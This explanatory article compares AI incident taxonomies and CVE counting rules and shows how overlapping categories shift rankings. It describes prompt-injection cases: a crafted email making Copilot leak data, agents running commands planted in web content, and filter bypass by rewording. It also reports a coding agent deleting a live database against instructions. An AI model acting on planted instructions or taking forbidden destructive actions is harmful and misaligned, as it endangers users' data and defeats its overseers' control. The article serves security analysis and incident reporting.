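# How overlapping categories in AI incident taxonomies affect reporting and priorities

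## What do the main AI incident and vulnerability schemes classify?

An artificial intelligence (AI) incident taxonomy is a set of defined categories for sorting records of flaws in AI software, attacks on it and harm it causes to people. No single taxonomy covers the field. Security engineers, researchers, intergovernmental bodies and legislators each built their own at different times and for different readers, and the same failure can appear in several of them under different names.

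In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, send private data to an outsider. The recipient did not have to click anything. Copilot fetched the email while answering the user's request, then followed the attacker's instructions in it. Security specialists call this prompt injection, meaning text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 events involving AI systems that mostly act through tools, classifies the case as "demonstrated" rather than "realized" because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

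Suppose a criminal uses the same trick and a confidential file leaks. Different people would record this differently. The vendor's engineers would describe the flaw they need to repair, a security analyst would describe the steps of the attack, and the editor of a public database would describe the event and its victim. A regulator would record whether the harm is serious enough for the law to apply.

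### The schemes and their counting units

A scheme's counting unit is what each of its entries stands for. In the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), each entry stands for a weakness, meaning a general type of mistake in software or hardware. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, released the first version in 2006, and MITRE's *A Community-Developed List of Software & Hardware Weakness Types* names the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency as sponsor. The list grew out of work in 2005, when, according to MITRE's history of the project, its staff sorted more than 1,500 real flaws into 290 types because their earlier groupings were too rough for companies that sell code-checking tools. MITRE now counts nearly 1,000 software weaknesses in CWE, and toolmakers use the list to state which mistakes their products look for. The leaked file would add to CWE only if it exposed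 a kind of mistake that the list lacked.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) assigns numbers to vulnerabilities, which are specific exploitable flaws in specific products. MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity* (2024) dates the launch to 1999. Software suppliers, researchers, bug bounty firms and national response teams assign the numbers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), so that people discussing a flaw can be sure they mean the same one. The rules define a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses", which links CVE to CWE, and they separate flaws mainly by whether engineers could fix one without fixing the other. A flaw in Copilot would therefore get one number, even if many customers lost files because of it.

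MITRE also runs ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists releases back to June 2021. ATLAS classifies techniques, the ways in which an attacker reaches a goal. MITRE draws the entries from observed attacks and from demonstrations by red teams, who attack systems to test them, and it took the format from ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. According to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026), companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase contribute through a project that began in 2024, and MITRE now updates the catalogue every month. ATLAS had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025; by August 2026, *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security company Expel, put the figures at 101 and 77. ATLAS records attacks separately,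 as case studies, and one case can involve many techniques. When MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, its staff mapped the patterns they found to ATLAS techniques and charted the flow of the attacks to look for the techniques attackers rely on.

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks categories of risk in software built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published the third version on August 4, 2026, for developers, data scientists and security staff, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. SC Media reports that prompt injection ranks first, ahead of sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. The other seven, in order, are supply chain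 risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, the exposure of hidden context, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. Lambros and Wilson (2026), two leaders of the project, explain in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* that the order comes mostly from a survey of practitioners, with a smaller weight for recorded incidents. OWASP keeps a separate top ten for AI agents.

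The AI Incident Database (AIID), which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, classifies events. Each entry, or incident, is an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. In a 2021 paper, Sean McGregor described the database as a way to stop failures from recurring. In September 2026, its newest entries included a case in which an AI note-taker had reportedly added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's medical record. Editors attach news stories and other documents, called "reports", to each incident. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from March 2026 of 5,499 reports and 1,366 incidents, or about four reports per incident. These figures come from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which relabels the AIID's incidents and so is not an independent sample of AI failures.

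The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to Kumar and colleagues, each entry is an incident or hazard derived from clusters of news stories. The OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not done so. The researchers' email to Copilot fits the definition of a hazard, while the criminal's could qualify as an incident, though the monitor would include it only if journalists reported it. The OECD has since built a common reporting framework on the same definition, for use across countries and sectors.

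Laws add their own categories, which cover events that pass a legal threshold and that companies must report. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a "serious incident" by its outcome, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, of 2025, uses "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event involving the most advanced models, and New York's RAISE Act adopted that definition (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). An ordinary leaked file would fit none of California's four kinds, but it might count under the European definition if the leak infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights. Some of the AI Act's obligations had not yet taken effect in July 2026, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026).

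| Scheme | Counting unit | Source of records | One label or many | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE | Type of mistake (weakness) | Real flaws and proposals from the security community | Supplies labels; one CVE record may carry several | Common language for the causes of flaws |
| CVE | Specific flaw in a product (vulnerability) | Suppliers, researchers and other authorised organisations | One number per flaw, one or more causes | Making sure that everyone means the same flaw |
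| MITRE ATLAS | Attack technique | Observed attacks, red-team demonstrations, outside submissions | Many techniques per case | Planning and testing defences |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Category of risk | Survey of practitioners, plus incident records | Holds no events; analysts who apply it choose | Deciding which risks to address first |
| AIID | Event with harm or near harm | Public submissions and news | Many; several optional taxonomies | Learning from past failures |
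| OECD monitor | Incident or hazard | Clustered news stories | Several fields: harm, severity, people affected, place | Following incidents across countries |
| Legal categories | Event above a legal threshold | Mandatory reports from companies | One category, with several ways to qualify | Alerting authorities |

### Cause, attack method and harm

The schemes use different units and also classify different things. CWE classifies the causes of a failure, ATLAS classifies the attacker's methods, and the legal categories rest largely on who was harmed and how. In the Copilot case, the cause is that text from a stranger could steer an assistant with access to private data. The attack method is prompt injection by email, and the harm, once the attack succeeds, is the loss of a confidential file.

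A failure need not have all of these. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database although users had repeatedly told it to change nothing. That event has a cause and a harm but no attacker, so a catalogue of attack techniques is of little use for classifying it. Kumar and colleagues count 92 failures without an adversary among their 487 records. Flaws without harm are more common. Their registry holds 285 records from researchers' demonstrations or the responsible disclosure of flaws, and only 5 involved harm to a real party. A database that admits only actual harm would, by its own definition, correctly leave out the other 280.

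Taxonomies within the incident databases also differ, with some sorting by cause and others by harm. The AIID hosts one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American policy institute, which separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. It also hosts the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which covers the technical reasons for a failure. The "methods" in this taxonomy are AI technologies such as neural networks, not methods of attack. Volunteers and researchers have not applied any of the hosted taxonomies to the full database.

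Sidhu and colleagues see little problem with this variety. They argue that conflicting definitions of an incident cause friction because a legal definition determines what companies must do, whereas several taxonomies can coexist and answer different questions. This argument holds as long as taxonomies keep cause, method and harm separate, but the OWASP list mixes them. Prompt injection and data poisoning are attacks. Sensitive information disclosure and misinformation are results. Excessive agency, which means giving a system more power to act than is safe, is a design flaw. The leaked file fits all three descriptions, so an analyst could correctly file it under any of them.

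### Terms for labels and agreement

Categories are mutually exclusive when their definitions allow each record to belong to only one. Kumar and colleagues assign each record one of four causal roles: the agent acted (380 records), the AI was the target (69), a person acted on its output (36), or the source only drew out a response (2). They marked the role as debatable in 113 records, so people can still disagree about how to classify real cases even when the definitions are mutually exclusive. Categories are exhaustive when every record fits at least one. OWASP's top ten for agents is not exhaustive for the same registry, because 36 records fall outside its scope, mostly failures of perception or planning in systems without generative AI.

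A single-label rule allows one category per record, and a multi-label rule allows as many as apply. The registry uses a multi-label rule for OWASP's agent categories. 451 records carry 964 labels, and 350 of those records have more than one. Under a single-label rule, the category definitions can still overlap, but whoever fills in the form must pick one category, so the data doesn't show the overlap.

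Double-counting means counting one event or flaw more than once. Duplicate records can cause it. Kumar and colleagues found that 115 of their 602 candidate records repeated others. Counting each of the 964 labels as a separate event would also cause it, giving more than twice the true number of records.

Precision and recall measure how well a person or program assigns a label. Precision is the share of records given the label that belong under it. If a program files 100 incidents under "vector and embedding weaknesses" and 13 belong there, its precision is 13%. Lambros and Wilson measured that precision for this category with their own classifier. Recall is the share of records belonging under the label that receive it. If the collection held 50 incidents that belonged in the category and the program found 13 of them, its recall would be 26%.

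Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels after removing the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers sort 100 incidents into attacks and accidents, and agree on 80. If each calls half of them attacks, they would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. If each calls 90 of them attacks, the agreement expected by chance rises to 82, and kappa falls to about −0.1. When one category is much larger than the other, reviewers can therefore agree on most incidents and still do no better than chance.

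### Overlaps and disputed events

People who complain that AI incident figures overlap may mean any of three different problems, and fixing one might not fix the others.

Categories can overlap within a single scheme. Lambros and Wilson give the example of a deepfake video that spreads political disinformation. Among the 20 candidate entries for the 2026 OWASP list, it counts as misinformation because it misleads, as weaponised abuse because someone made it to do damage, and as a cross-modal bypass because it works through video. They attribute the confusion to the categories, since human reviewers also found the boundary hard to draw. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether incident categories can be both mutually exclusive and exhaustive without being too coarse to be informative.

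Labels from different schemes can overlap and all be correct. The flaw in Copilot, for example, can have a CVE number, a CWE label, a set of ATLAS techniques and an OWASP category. Problems arise only when someone adds these entries together or mistakes one for another. The usual aid is a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one scheme to those of another. OWASP (2026) expanded its mappings to ATLAS, CWE and the frameworks of the US standards agency NIST in its latest edition. However, readers cannot use a crosswalk to determine whether two records describe the same event.

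Even if everyone used identical categories, people would still disagree about what counts as a single event. If the criminal sends his email to forty companies, CVE still lists one vulnerability, and the registry of Kumar and colleagues would have one record for the whole campaign, regardless of the number of victims. Someone who counts by victim has forty incidents. The AIID can also record similar events that involve the same system as "variants". The unsolved problems listed by Sidhu and colleagues include when one incident ends and the next begins, whether a recurring failure counts once or every time, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people or deployments.

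## How do overlapping categories change a count?

In an invented set of 100 incidents, 20 fit only category A, 25 only B, 15 only C, and 40 both A and B. A could be prompt injection and B the disclosure of sensitive information, which overlap in cases like the leaked Copilot file. Everyone agrees on the facts of each incident, but someone has to decide where to count the 40 shared ones.

Under a multi-label rule, each shared incident counts under both A and B. That gives A 60 incidents, B 65 and C 15, or 140 labels for 100 incidents. Under a single-label rule, each shared incident goes to one category, and the analyst needs a way to choose which. Analysts can also count half of each shared incident under A and half under B.

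| What happens to the 40 shared incidents | A | B | C | Total | Largest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They count under both A and B | 60 | 65 | 15 | 140 | B |
| They all go to A | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 | A |
| They all go to B | 20 | 65 | 15 | 100 | B |
| Half of each goes to A and half to B | 40 | 45 | 15 | 100 | B |

Suppose 20 incidents fit only category A, 25 fit only category B, and 40 fit both, and each incident is counted once. A leads B by 35 if every shared incident is filed under A, and trails by 45 if they are all filed under B. Without a rule for which category takes priority, analysts decide case by case. If they file s of the shared incidents under A, then A has 20 + s incidents and B has 65 − s, so A takes the lead once s reaches 23. Two analysts who file 22 and 23 of the shared incidents under A would therefore publish opposite rankings.

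A change in the counting rule can also look like a trend. Suppose a database's editors assign all shared incidents to A one year and switch to multi-label counting the next. Even if the incidents were the same in both years, B's count would rise from 25 to 65.

Category C doesn't overlap with any other category, so its count is 15 under every rule, but its share depends on whether analysts divide by incidents or by labels. C makes up 15% of incidents but only 15 of 140 labels, or about 11%. The more A and B overlap, the smaller C's share of labels becomes. Analysts can avoid this by dividing by incidents, which gives 60% for A, 65% for B and 15% for C, but these percentages add up to 140%.

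American overdose statistics count some deaths in more than one category. Brown (2025), in *CDC: Drug Overdose Deaths Down More Than 25 Percent in 2024*, lists 54,743 deaths involving opioids, 29,456 involving psychostimulants such as methamphetamine and 22,174 involving cocaine. These add up to 106,373, but only 80,391 people died. The US health agency CDC, in *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease Almost 27% in 2024* (2025), warns in a footnote that one death may involve several drugs. The figure for each drug is sound on its own, but adding the figures together overstates the number of deaths.

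### Splitting and merging categories

The breadth of a category affects the ranking as much as the rule for counting shared incidents does. If the editors assign all 40 shared incidents to A, then A has 60, B has 25 and C has 15. Replacing A with three narrower categories of 20 incidents each would make B the largest. Merging categories can also change which one is largest. If the editors split the shared incidents evenly between A and B, B leads with 45, but a merged category of A and C would have 55.

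Under multi-label counting, adding the totals of two overlapping categories overstates how many incidents they contain, because shared incidents are counted twice. Adding the totals for A and B (60 and 65) gives 125, which is more than the whole collection. They share 40 incidents, so together they contain 85.

MITRE ran into both problems with its Top 25, an annual ranking of the most dangerous weaknesses in CWE. The score multiplies how often a weakness appears in CVE records by the average severity of those vulnerabilities. In earlier years, MITRE's staff converted every label to a simplified set of 130 weaknesses, and a narrow label outside the set counted towards its nearest broader parent. MITRE dropped this step in 2025. The broad entry CWE-269 covers mistakes in managing user privileges. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), it had 219 records under its own label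 that year and would have had 633 with those of its narrower "children". Both numbers come from the same year's records, so they differ only because of how the records were counted. CWE-269 fell off the list, and MITRE thinks the larger figure would probably have kept it on.

Splitting a family of related mistakes into smaller categories can hide it, or give it several places in a ranking if the categories are large enough. SecurityWeek (2025) lists three types of buffer overflow among the new entries, at ranks 11, 14 and 16. A reader who counts entries might conclude that buffer overflows had suddenly become a bigger problem.

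The parent and child categories also caused double-counting. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) describes one organisation, with 1,884 records in the data, that often gave a vulnerability both a specific label and the broader label above it. The ranking uses every label, so flaws already counted under specific categories also raised the counts for broad ones. MITRE removed the broader label wherever that organisation had also supplied the specific one.

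### Correcting for labelling errors

So far every label has been correct. Real collections also contain wrong labels, and someone who knows the precision and recall for a category can use them to estimate the true count:

true count = observed count × precision ÷ recall

Multiplying a category's count by the program's precision removes the records that don't belong, and dividing the result by recall accounts for the records the program missed. Suppose a program files 80 incidents under a category, with a precision of 0.13 and a recall of 0.5. About 10 of the 80 belong there (80 × 0.13 = 10.4). Those are half of all the incidents that belong, so the true count is about 21 (10.4 ÷ 0.5 = 20.8). The precision is the OWASP incident study's figure for vector and embedding weaknesses, and the other two numbers are invented.

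Low precision lowers the estimate and low recall raises it. Under this formula, a category with low precision gets an upward correction only if its recall is even lower. Lambros and Wilson omit this condition when they write at one point that categories with low precision get large upward corrections. If precision and recall are equal, the raw count is already correct, because the program wrongly includes as many records as it misses. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) gives an example of an imperfect program that correctly counts 1,000 positive cases because its errors cancel.

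The estimate is fragile when precision is low. In the case above, a precision of 0.20 instead of 0.13 would raise the estimate from 21 to 32. With precision still at 0.13, a recall of 0.25 instead of 0.5 would raise it to 42. A reviewer who has checked only a few dozen labels can't reliably tell these values apart.

Precision also depends on how common the category is. If the same program sorts a collection in which the category is rarer, a larger share of what it files there will be wrong, even though it handles each kind of record as before. Statisticians therefore often use a version with the true positive rate, which is another name for recall, and the false positive rate, which is the share of records outside the category that the program wrongly puts in it. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) sets it out as follows:

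true share = (observed share − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If the 80 incidents came from a collection of 1,000, about 70 of the 979 records that belong in other categories would be mislabeled, a false positive rate of 0.071. The true share is then (0.080 − 0.071) ÷ (0.500 − 0.071), or about 2.1%, which is again 21 incidents.

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) traces this correction back at least to Gart and Buck in 1966 and notes that the corrected shares can fall below zero or fail to add up to 100%. With the error rates above, an observed share of 5% would give a corrected share of about −5%. Such a result usually means that the error rates don't suit the data. The method works only if the program makes mistakes at the same rates on new records as on the records that reviewers checked, an assumption stated in *Estimating prevalence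 with precision and accuracy* (2025). This assumption is hard to meet for AI incidents because the systems and the sources of reports keep changing.

Ambiguous categories cause a worse problem, because precision and recall require a right answer for every record. In the example of 100 incidents, a program might file all 60 that fit A under A. A reviewer who gives A priority accepts all 60 labels, so precision and recall are both 1 and the corrected count is 60. A reviewer who gives B priority accepts only the 20 that don't also fit B, so precision is one third, recall is 1, and the corrected count is 20. Neither reviewer has made an error. The correction replaces the program's treatment of shared incidents with the reviewer's.

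Checking more records would not narrow the gap between the two reviewers. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge this limit for the three OWASP candidates that a single deepfake can fit. The overlap inflates the count for whichever category the program tends to choose, and their statistical model cannot remove that effect.

### What the FBI's hierarchy rule left out

For decades, the hierarchy rule in the FBI's Summary Reporting System, which dated from 1930, required American police to report only the most serious offence in an incident. The order, from most to least serious, was murder, rape, robbery, aggravated assault, burglary, larceny (theft without a break-in or force) and motor vehicle theft. Arson and human trafficking were exceptions that police always reported. If one man robbed a woman at gunpoint while another raped her, the national figures would show a rape and no robbery.

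The replacement, the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), allows up to ten offences per incident. The FBI began collecting data through it in 1991 and made it the only national system on January 1, 2021. During the long overlap, analysts could take the newer records, apply the old rule to them and see what disappeared. FBI's *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics, 2019* (2023) gives these results:

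| Offence, most serious first | Count under the hierarchy rule | Count under NIBRS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 6,590 | 6,590 | none |
| Rape | 62,657 | 64,041 | +2.2% |
| Robbery | 92,365 | 92,934 | +0.6% |
| Aggravated assault | 333,793 | 337,793 | +1.2% |
| Burglary | 487,353 | 476,549 | −2.2% |
| Larceny | 2,119,244 | 2,193,678 | +3.5% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 304,800 | 318,516 | +4.5% |

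The pattern is mostly what you would expect from the invented example. The murder count lost nothing, because murder always had priority. Motor vehicle theft lost the largest share of its count, because it ranked last and any other offence on the list displaced it.

The burglary count moved the other way because the rule for what counts as one burglary changed. When thieves broke into a storage facility, the old system counted a burglary for every storage unit they entered, while NIBRS counts one burglary. This change affected the burglary count more than the end of the hierarchy rule did.

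The rape figure needs some caution. The FBI attributes the 1,384 missing rapes to incidents that also involved a murder, which would be about one rape for every five murders. The FBI's *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics* (2015), a similar exercise on 2014 data, found only 12 missing rapes. Neither document explains the gap, and a hundredfold rise in five years is hard to believe.

The changes are small and don't change the ranking. Larceny comes first under both systems, followed by burglary, aggravated assault, motor vehicle theft, robbery, rape and murder. This is partly because few incidents were affected. In 2014, 10.6% of incidents involved more than one offence, but the hierarchy rule suppressed an offence in only 1.1% of them, since it covered just a few of the 49 offence types in NIBRS. The gaps between the categories were also too large for any plausible treatment of shared incidents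 to make robbery more common than larceny.

Category rankings are more sensitive to the counting rule in AI incident data. In the invented example, 40% of incidents fall into more than one category, and the share can be higher in real collections. In the registry of Kumar and colleagues, 78% of the records with an OWASP agent category have more than one such category. With that much overlap, the choice of rule could easily decide which category comes first.

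The rule also affected reporting. According to the FBI, some police chiefs were slow to join the new system because they feared that the public would read a higher count as a rise in crime and blame them for it. Cost held others back, and the FBI does not estimate how much each reason mattered. By 2019, 8,497 agencies had joined, just over half of those that sent the FBI crime data. The fear seems to have been exaggerated, since the Congressional Research Service reviewed several studies of the transition and none had found a significant change in reported crime rates.

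### Underlying and contributing causes of death

Overlap is far more common in death records. Of the 183,131 deaths registered in Australia in 2023, 79% involved more than one cause, according to *How many deaths and how many causes?* from the national health statistics agency, AIHW. Official rankings still use one underlying cause per death. The World Health Organization (WHO) defines it as the disease or injury that set off the chain of events leading to death, or the circumstances of a fatal accident or act of violence. Rankings use this cause because preventing the start of the chain prevents everything after it. Doctors also record the other conditions on the death certificate, so researchers can count the same deaths under different rules.

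In *Quantifying cause-related mortality in Australia, incorporating multiple causes*, Bishop, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues (2022) counted the causes of 469,658 deaths from 2015 to 2017 in three ways. The first method counted only the underlying cause of each death. The second counted every death certificate that mentioned a condition. The third divided each death into shares that add up to one, with half going to the underlying cause and the other half split equally among the contributing conditions. If there were no contributing conditions, the underlying cause received the whole death. The table shows ranks, with numbers of deaths in brackets.

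| Condition | Underlying cause only | Any mention | Weighted shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 1st (57,685) | 1st (106,547) | 1st (49,886) |
| Lung cancer | 4th (25,142) | 12th (27,392) | 5th (20,774) |
| Suicide | 9th (9,132) | below 20th | 19th (5,850) |
| Kidney failure | 17th (6,708) | 5th (57,767) | 8th (12,120) |
| High blood pressure | below 20th | 4th (60,298) | 10th (9,897) |

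Ischaemic heart disease, dementia and stroke took the top three places under all three methods. Below them, the order depends heavily on the method. High blood pressure is common on death certificates, but doctors and coders seldom treat it as the start of the chain of events leading to death, so it is almost absent from a single-label count. Lung cancer resembles category C in the invented example. Its count barely changes when every mention is included, but it drops eight places because the counts for other conditions rise so much.

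American figures show a similar gap for high blood pressure. CDC's *Hypertension in the United States* (2020) ranks it 13th among causes of death in 2018, with nearly 36,000 deaths. CDC's *High Blood Pressure Facts* lists it as a primary or contributing cause of 680,179 deaths in 2024. A campaigner could truthfully quote either number, although no real change in health between 2018 and 2024 could explain a nineteenfold increase.

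Dividing a case among categories by weighted shares requires someone to choose the weights. Piffaretti, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying cause-related mortality by weighting multiple causes of death*, give the example of a death certificate that lists pneumonia, chronic respiratory failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), diabetes and dementia. COPD is the underlying cause, and it led to the respiratory failure and pneumonia. With equal weights, each condition receives a fifth of the death. If the underlying cause receives half and the other four split the rest equally, each of those receives an eighth. In the version the researchers prefer, COPD receives half, diabetes and dementia receive a quarter each, and respiratory failure and pneumonia receive nothing because they are consequences of COPD.

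For all French deaths in 2010, equal weights lowered the calculated death rate for cancers and other tumours by 36% compared with the usual method, and the preferred version lowered it by 7%. Piffaretti and colleagues concede that a weight of one half is subjective, but add that assigning the whole death to the underlying cause is subjective too. That is a fair reply to anyone who considers single-label counts neutral.

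Changing only the width of the categories can also reorder causes of death. *Burden of suicide presented as one of the leading causes of death* (Gjertsen, Bruzzone and Griffiths, 2019) ranks the underlying causes of 4.9 million deaths in the European Union in 2014 in two ways. With broad categories, circulatory diseases came first with 37.1% of deaths, followed by cancer with 26.4%. With circulatory diseases, cancers and accidents split into narrower types, stroke and related diseases came first with 8.5%. Accidents had ranked fifth as one category, but none of their parts reached the top ten. Suicide fell from 11th to 15th, though its count stayed at 57,715 deaths, because individual cancers and heart attacks now ranked above it.

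Official bodies disagree on how wide the categories should be. *Dashboard With Bump Charts to Visualize the Changes in the Rankings* (Tai, Chi and colleagues, 2023) compares two lists of causes of death, a US list with 52 categories and a WHO list with 65. Heart disease and cancer held the top two places on the US list in every year from 1999 to 2021. The WHO list splits both into narrower categories, and there ischaemic heart disease and dementia led from 2008 to 2019. The WHO list also merges Alzheimer's disease with other dementias. Among American women, this merged category ranked first from 2014 to 2020, while Alzheimer's alone ranked fourth or fifth on the US list.

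In 2017, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) published two rankings of causes of death in England and Wales. Cancer came first among broad groups, with 28.1% of deaths, but dementia came first when ONS split cancer by type. ONS did this to give policymakers enough detail to act on, which is sensible because lung and breast cancer need different prevention. Dementia was still first in 2025, with 12.7% of deaths, according to ONS's *Death registration summary statistics, England and Wales* (2026). Coding changes in 2011 and 2014 had also moved some deaths into dementia from other categories.

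The Alzheimer's Society's *Dementia is the UK's biggest killer* uses the UK ranking of causes of death to argue that dementia should be a higher priority. It openly explains that the ranking treats dementia as one group but lists cancers separately. Gjertsen and colleagues worry about less open cases, in which advocates choose whichever grouping favours their cause. They recommend standard lists so that political motives and funding do not determine the order. A standard list would stop people from choosing categories after seeing the results, though whoever writes it would still decide which causes to split.

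Even on a fixed list, a higher rank does not necessarily mean a larger problem. Between 2013 and 2020, dementia rose from second to first among causes of death for American women on the WHO list, although its share of deaths fell from 12.1% to 10.9%.

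## When does an AI flaw get a CVE record, and which CWE label does it carry?

Software flaws have no natural unit for counting. One engineer can count one flaw in a faulty AI assistant where another counts five, and the same flaw can appear in dozens of products. The CVE Program therefore has rules for what counts as a single vulnerability. The current version, 4.2.0, took effect on August 25, 2026.

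Numbering authorities, the organisations that assign CVE numbers, have a lot of discretion under these rules because most of the rules about counting use "should", which marks a recommendation, rather than "must", which marks a duty. New rules don't apply to existing records, so anyone who counts AI vulnerabilities over several years is mixing records made under different rules.

### What counts as a vulnerability

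A flaw qualifies for a CVE record if it is in a product, an attacker can exploit it, and the result harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that secrets leak, someone changes data without permission, or a service stops working. The definition also covers conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. A chatbot that invents a court case would normally not qualify, because it misleads the user without breaching anyone's security. The Replit agent that deleted a live database would normally not qualify either, unless an attacker could have made it do so. Both cases still belong in a database of AI incidents.

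Under rule 4.2.3, authorities must not base their decision solely on the type of technology, such as AI or cloud services, so they can't reject a flaw merely because it involves a language model. This principle dates from the 2024 revision. According to the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Session Summaries 2024* (2024), CVE Board member Art Manion presented technology-neutral assignment to the authorities as one of that year's significant changes.

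Rule 4.1.6 is more restrictive for AI. Under this rule, bypassing an inherently imperfect detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Many companies put a filter in front of their model to catch malicious instructions, and such filters always miss some. Rewording a request until the filter lets it through should therefore not get a CVE record, but a coding mistake that makes the filter read only the first thousand words of a document can. Many cases fall in between. The rule sets no threshold for "fundamentally ineffective", so a filter that misses 40% of attacks might fit that description or be merely imperfect.

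If an authority still can't decide whether to assign a CVE number after a reasonable effort, it should assign one so that people can at least identify and discuss the issue. Under the CVE Program's stricter guidance on using AI to assess flaws, finders should not assign a number if the flaw is reachable only in installations that are unsupported or have no meaningful relevance to real-world security.

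The product's supplier usually gets the first chance to decide whether a flaw gets a CVE record. If the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must make its own decision. If the Root decides the flaw is a vulnerability, it must have another authority assign the CVE number. A supplier can therefore delay a CVE record for a public flaw, but it can't block one by refusing.

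### One flaw in 50 products

The main test for separate vulnerabilities is whether each flaw can be fixed independently. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a toolkit for building AI agents, had two flaws that an attacker could trigger with a crafted prompt. One let the attacker run code without the human approval the tool was supposed to require, according to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. The other, which appears in CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a list of CVE records kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, revealed cloud credentials and API keys that the toolkit should have masked. Amazon fixed the first in version 0.8.5 and the second in 0.8.6, so they were separate vulnerabilities. If one error occurs only when another does, authorities should treat the two as one vulnerability.

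When engineers can't tell whether two issues need one fix or two, rule 4.2.12 recommends a single CVE number. If it's unclear whether several products share the same faulty code, rule 4.2.13 recommends a separate number for each. A CVE count can therefore be too low or too high, depending on what the authority was unsure about.

Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's function or specification. Suppose 50 AI assistants use the same function to load web pages into a language model's prompt, and an attacker can take over any of them by hiding instructions in a page. If nobody could use that function securely, authorities must assign a single number. If a secure way of using it exists, they must assign 50, one to each assistant known to be vulnerable. They should also assign 50 if they aren't sure whether a secure way exists.

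| Why the 50 products are vulnerable | CVE numbers | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| They contain the same faulty code | 1 | 4.2.13 |
| They have similar flaws in separate code | 50 | 4.2.13 |
| They may or may not share the faulty code | 50 | 4.2.13 |
| They use a function that has no secure use | 1 | 4.2.14 |
| They use a function insecurely, but a secure way exists | 50 | 4.2.14 |
| They use a function that may or may not have a secure use | 50 | 4.2.14 |

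For prompt injection, people can reasonably disagree about which row applies. According to the CWE entry, a model often cannot tell malicious instructions from legitimate ones because its designers built it to treat all instructions as legitimate. That supports assigning a single CVE number. But a developer can limit the damage by restricting which commands an agent may run or by asking a person to approve them. If using a model with such limits counts as secure use, each product without them has its own vulnerability.

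Numbering authorities seem to take the second view in practice. In October 2026 the security company VulnCheck assigned separate CVE numbers to two AI agents, Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha, that ran commands planted in web content. CIRCL's copies of the records describe almost the same problem in both agents, which had neither a list of permitted commands nor a step for human approval.

Whether the example counts as one vulnerability or 50 can easily decide a ranking. In a collection with 30 other AI flaws, prompt injection would account for either 1 of 31 records (about 3%) or 50 of 80 (about 63%). Under rule 4.2.14, the count also depends on whether the person counting thinks good design can prevent prompt injection. They would count 50 vulnerabilities if they think it can, and one if they think the problem has no solution. If researchers found a reliable defence, the correct count would therefore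 go up.

Even the figure of 50 is correct only if somebody has tested all 50 products, because only products known to be vulnerable get CVE numbers. Authorities can also merge or split these numbers later, so a year's total can change after the year ends.

### Can a model have a CVE?

People disagree about whether an AI model, as opposed to the software around it, can have a flaw that qualifies for a CVE number.

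NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models. A model is a file of numerical parameters that other software loads and runs. NVIDIA compares it to a database. When an attacker steals data by entering database commands into a web form, the database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed the commands on. Similarly, a model that follows a malicious prompt is processing text as it always does, and the application should have controlled who could send the prompt or what could happen next.

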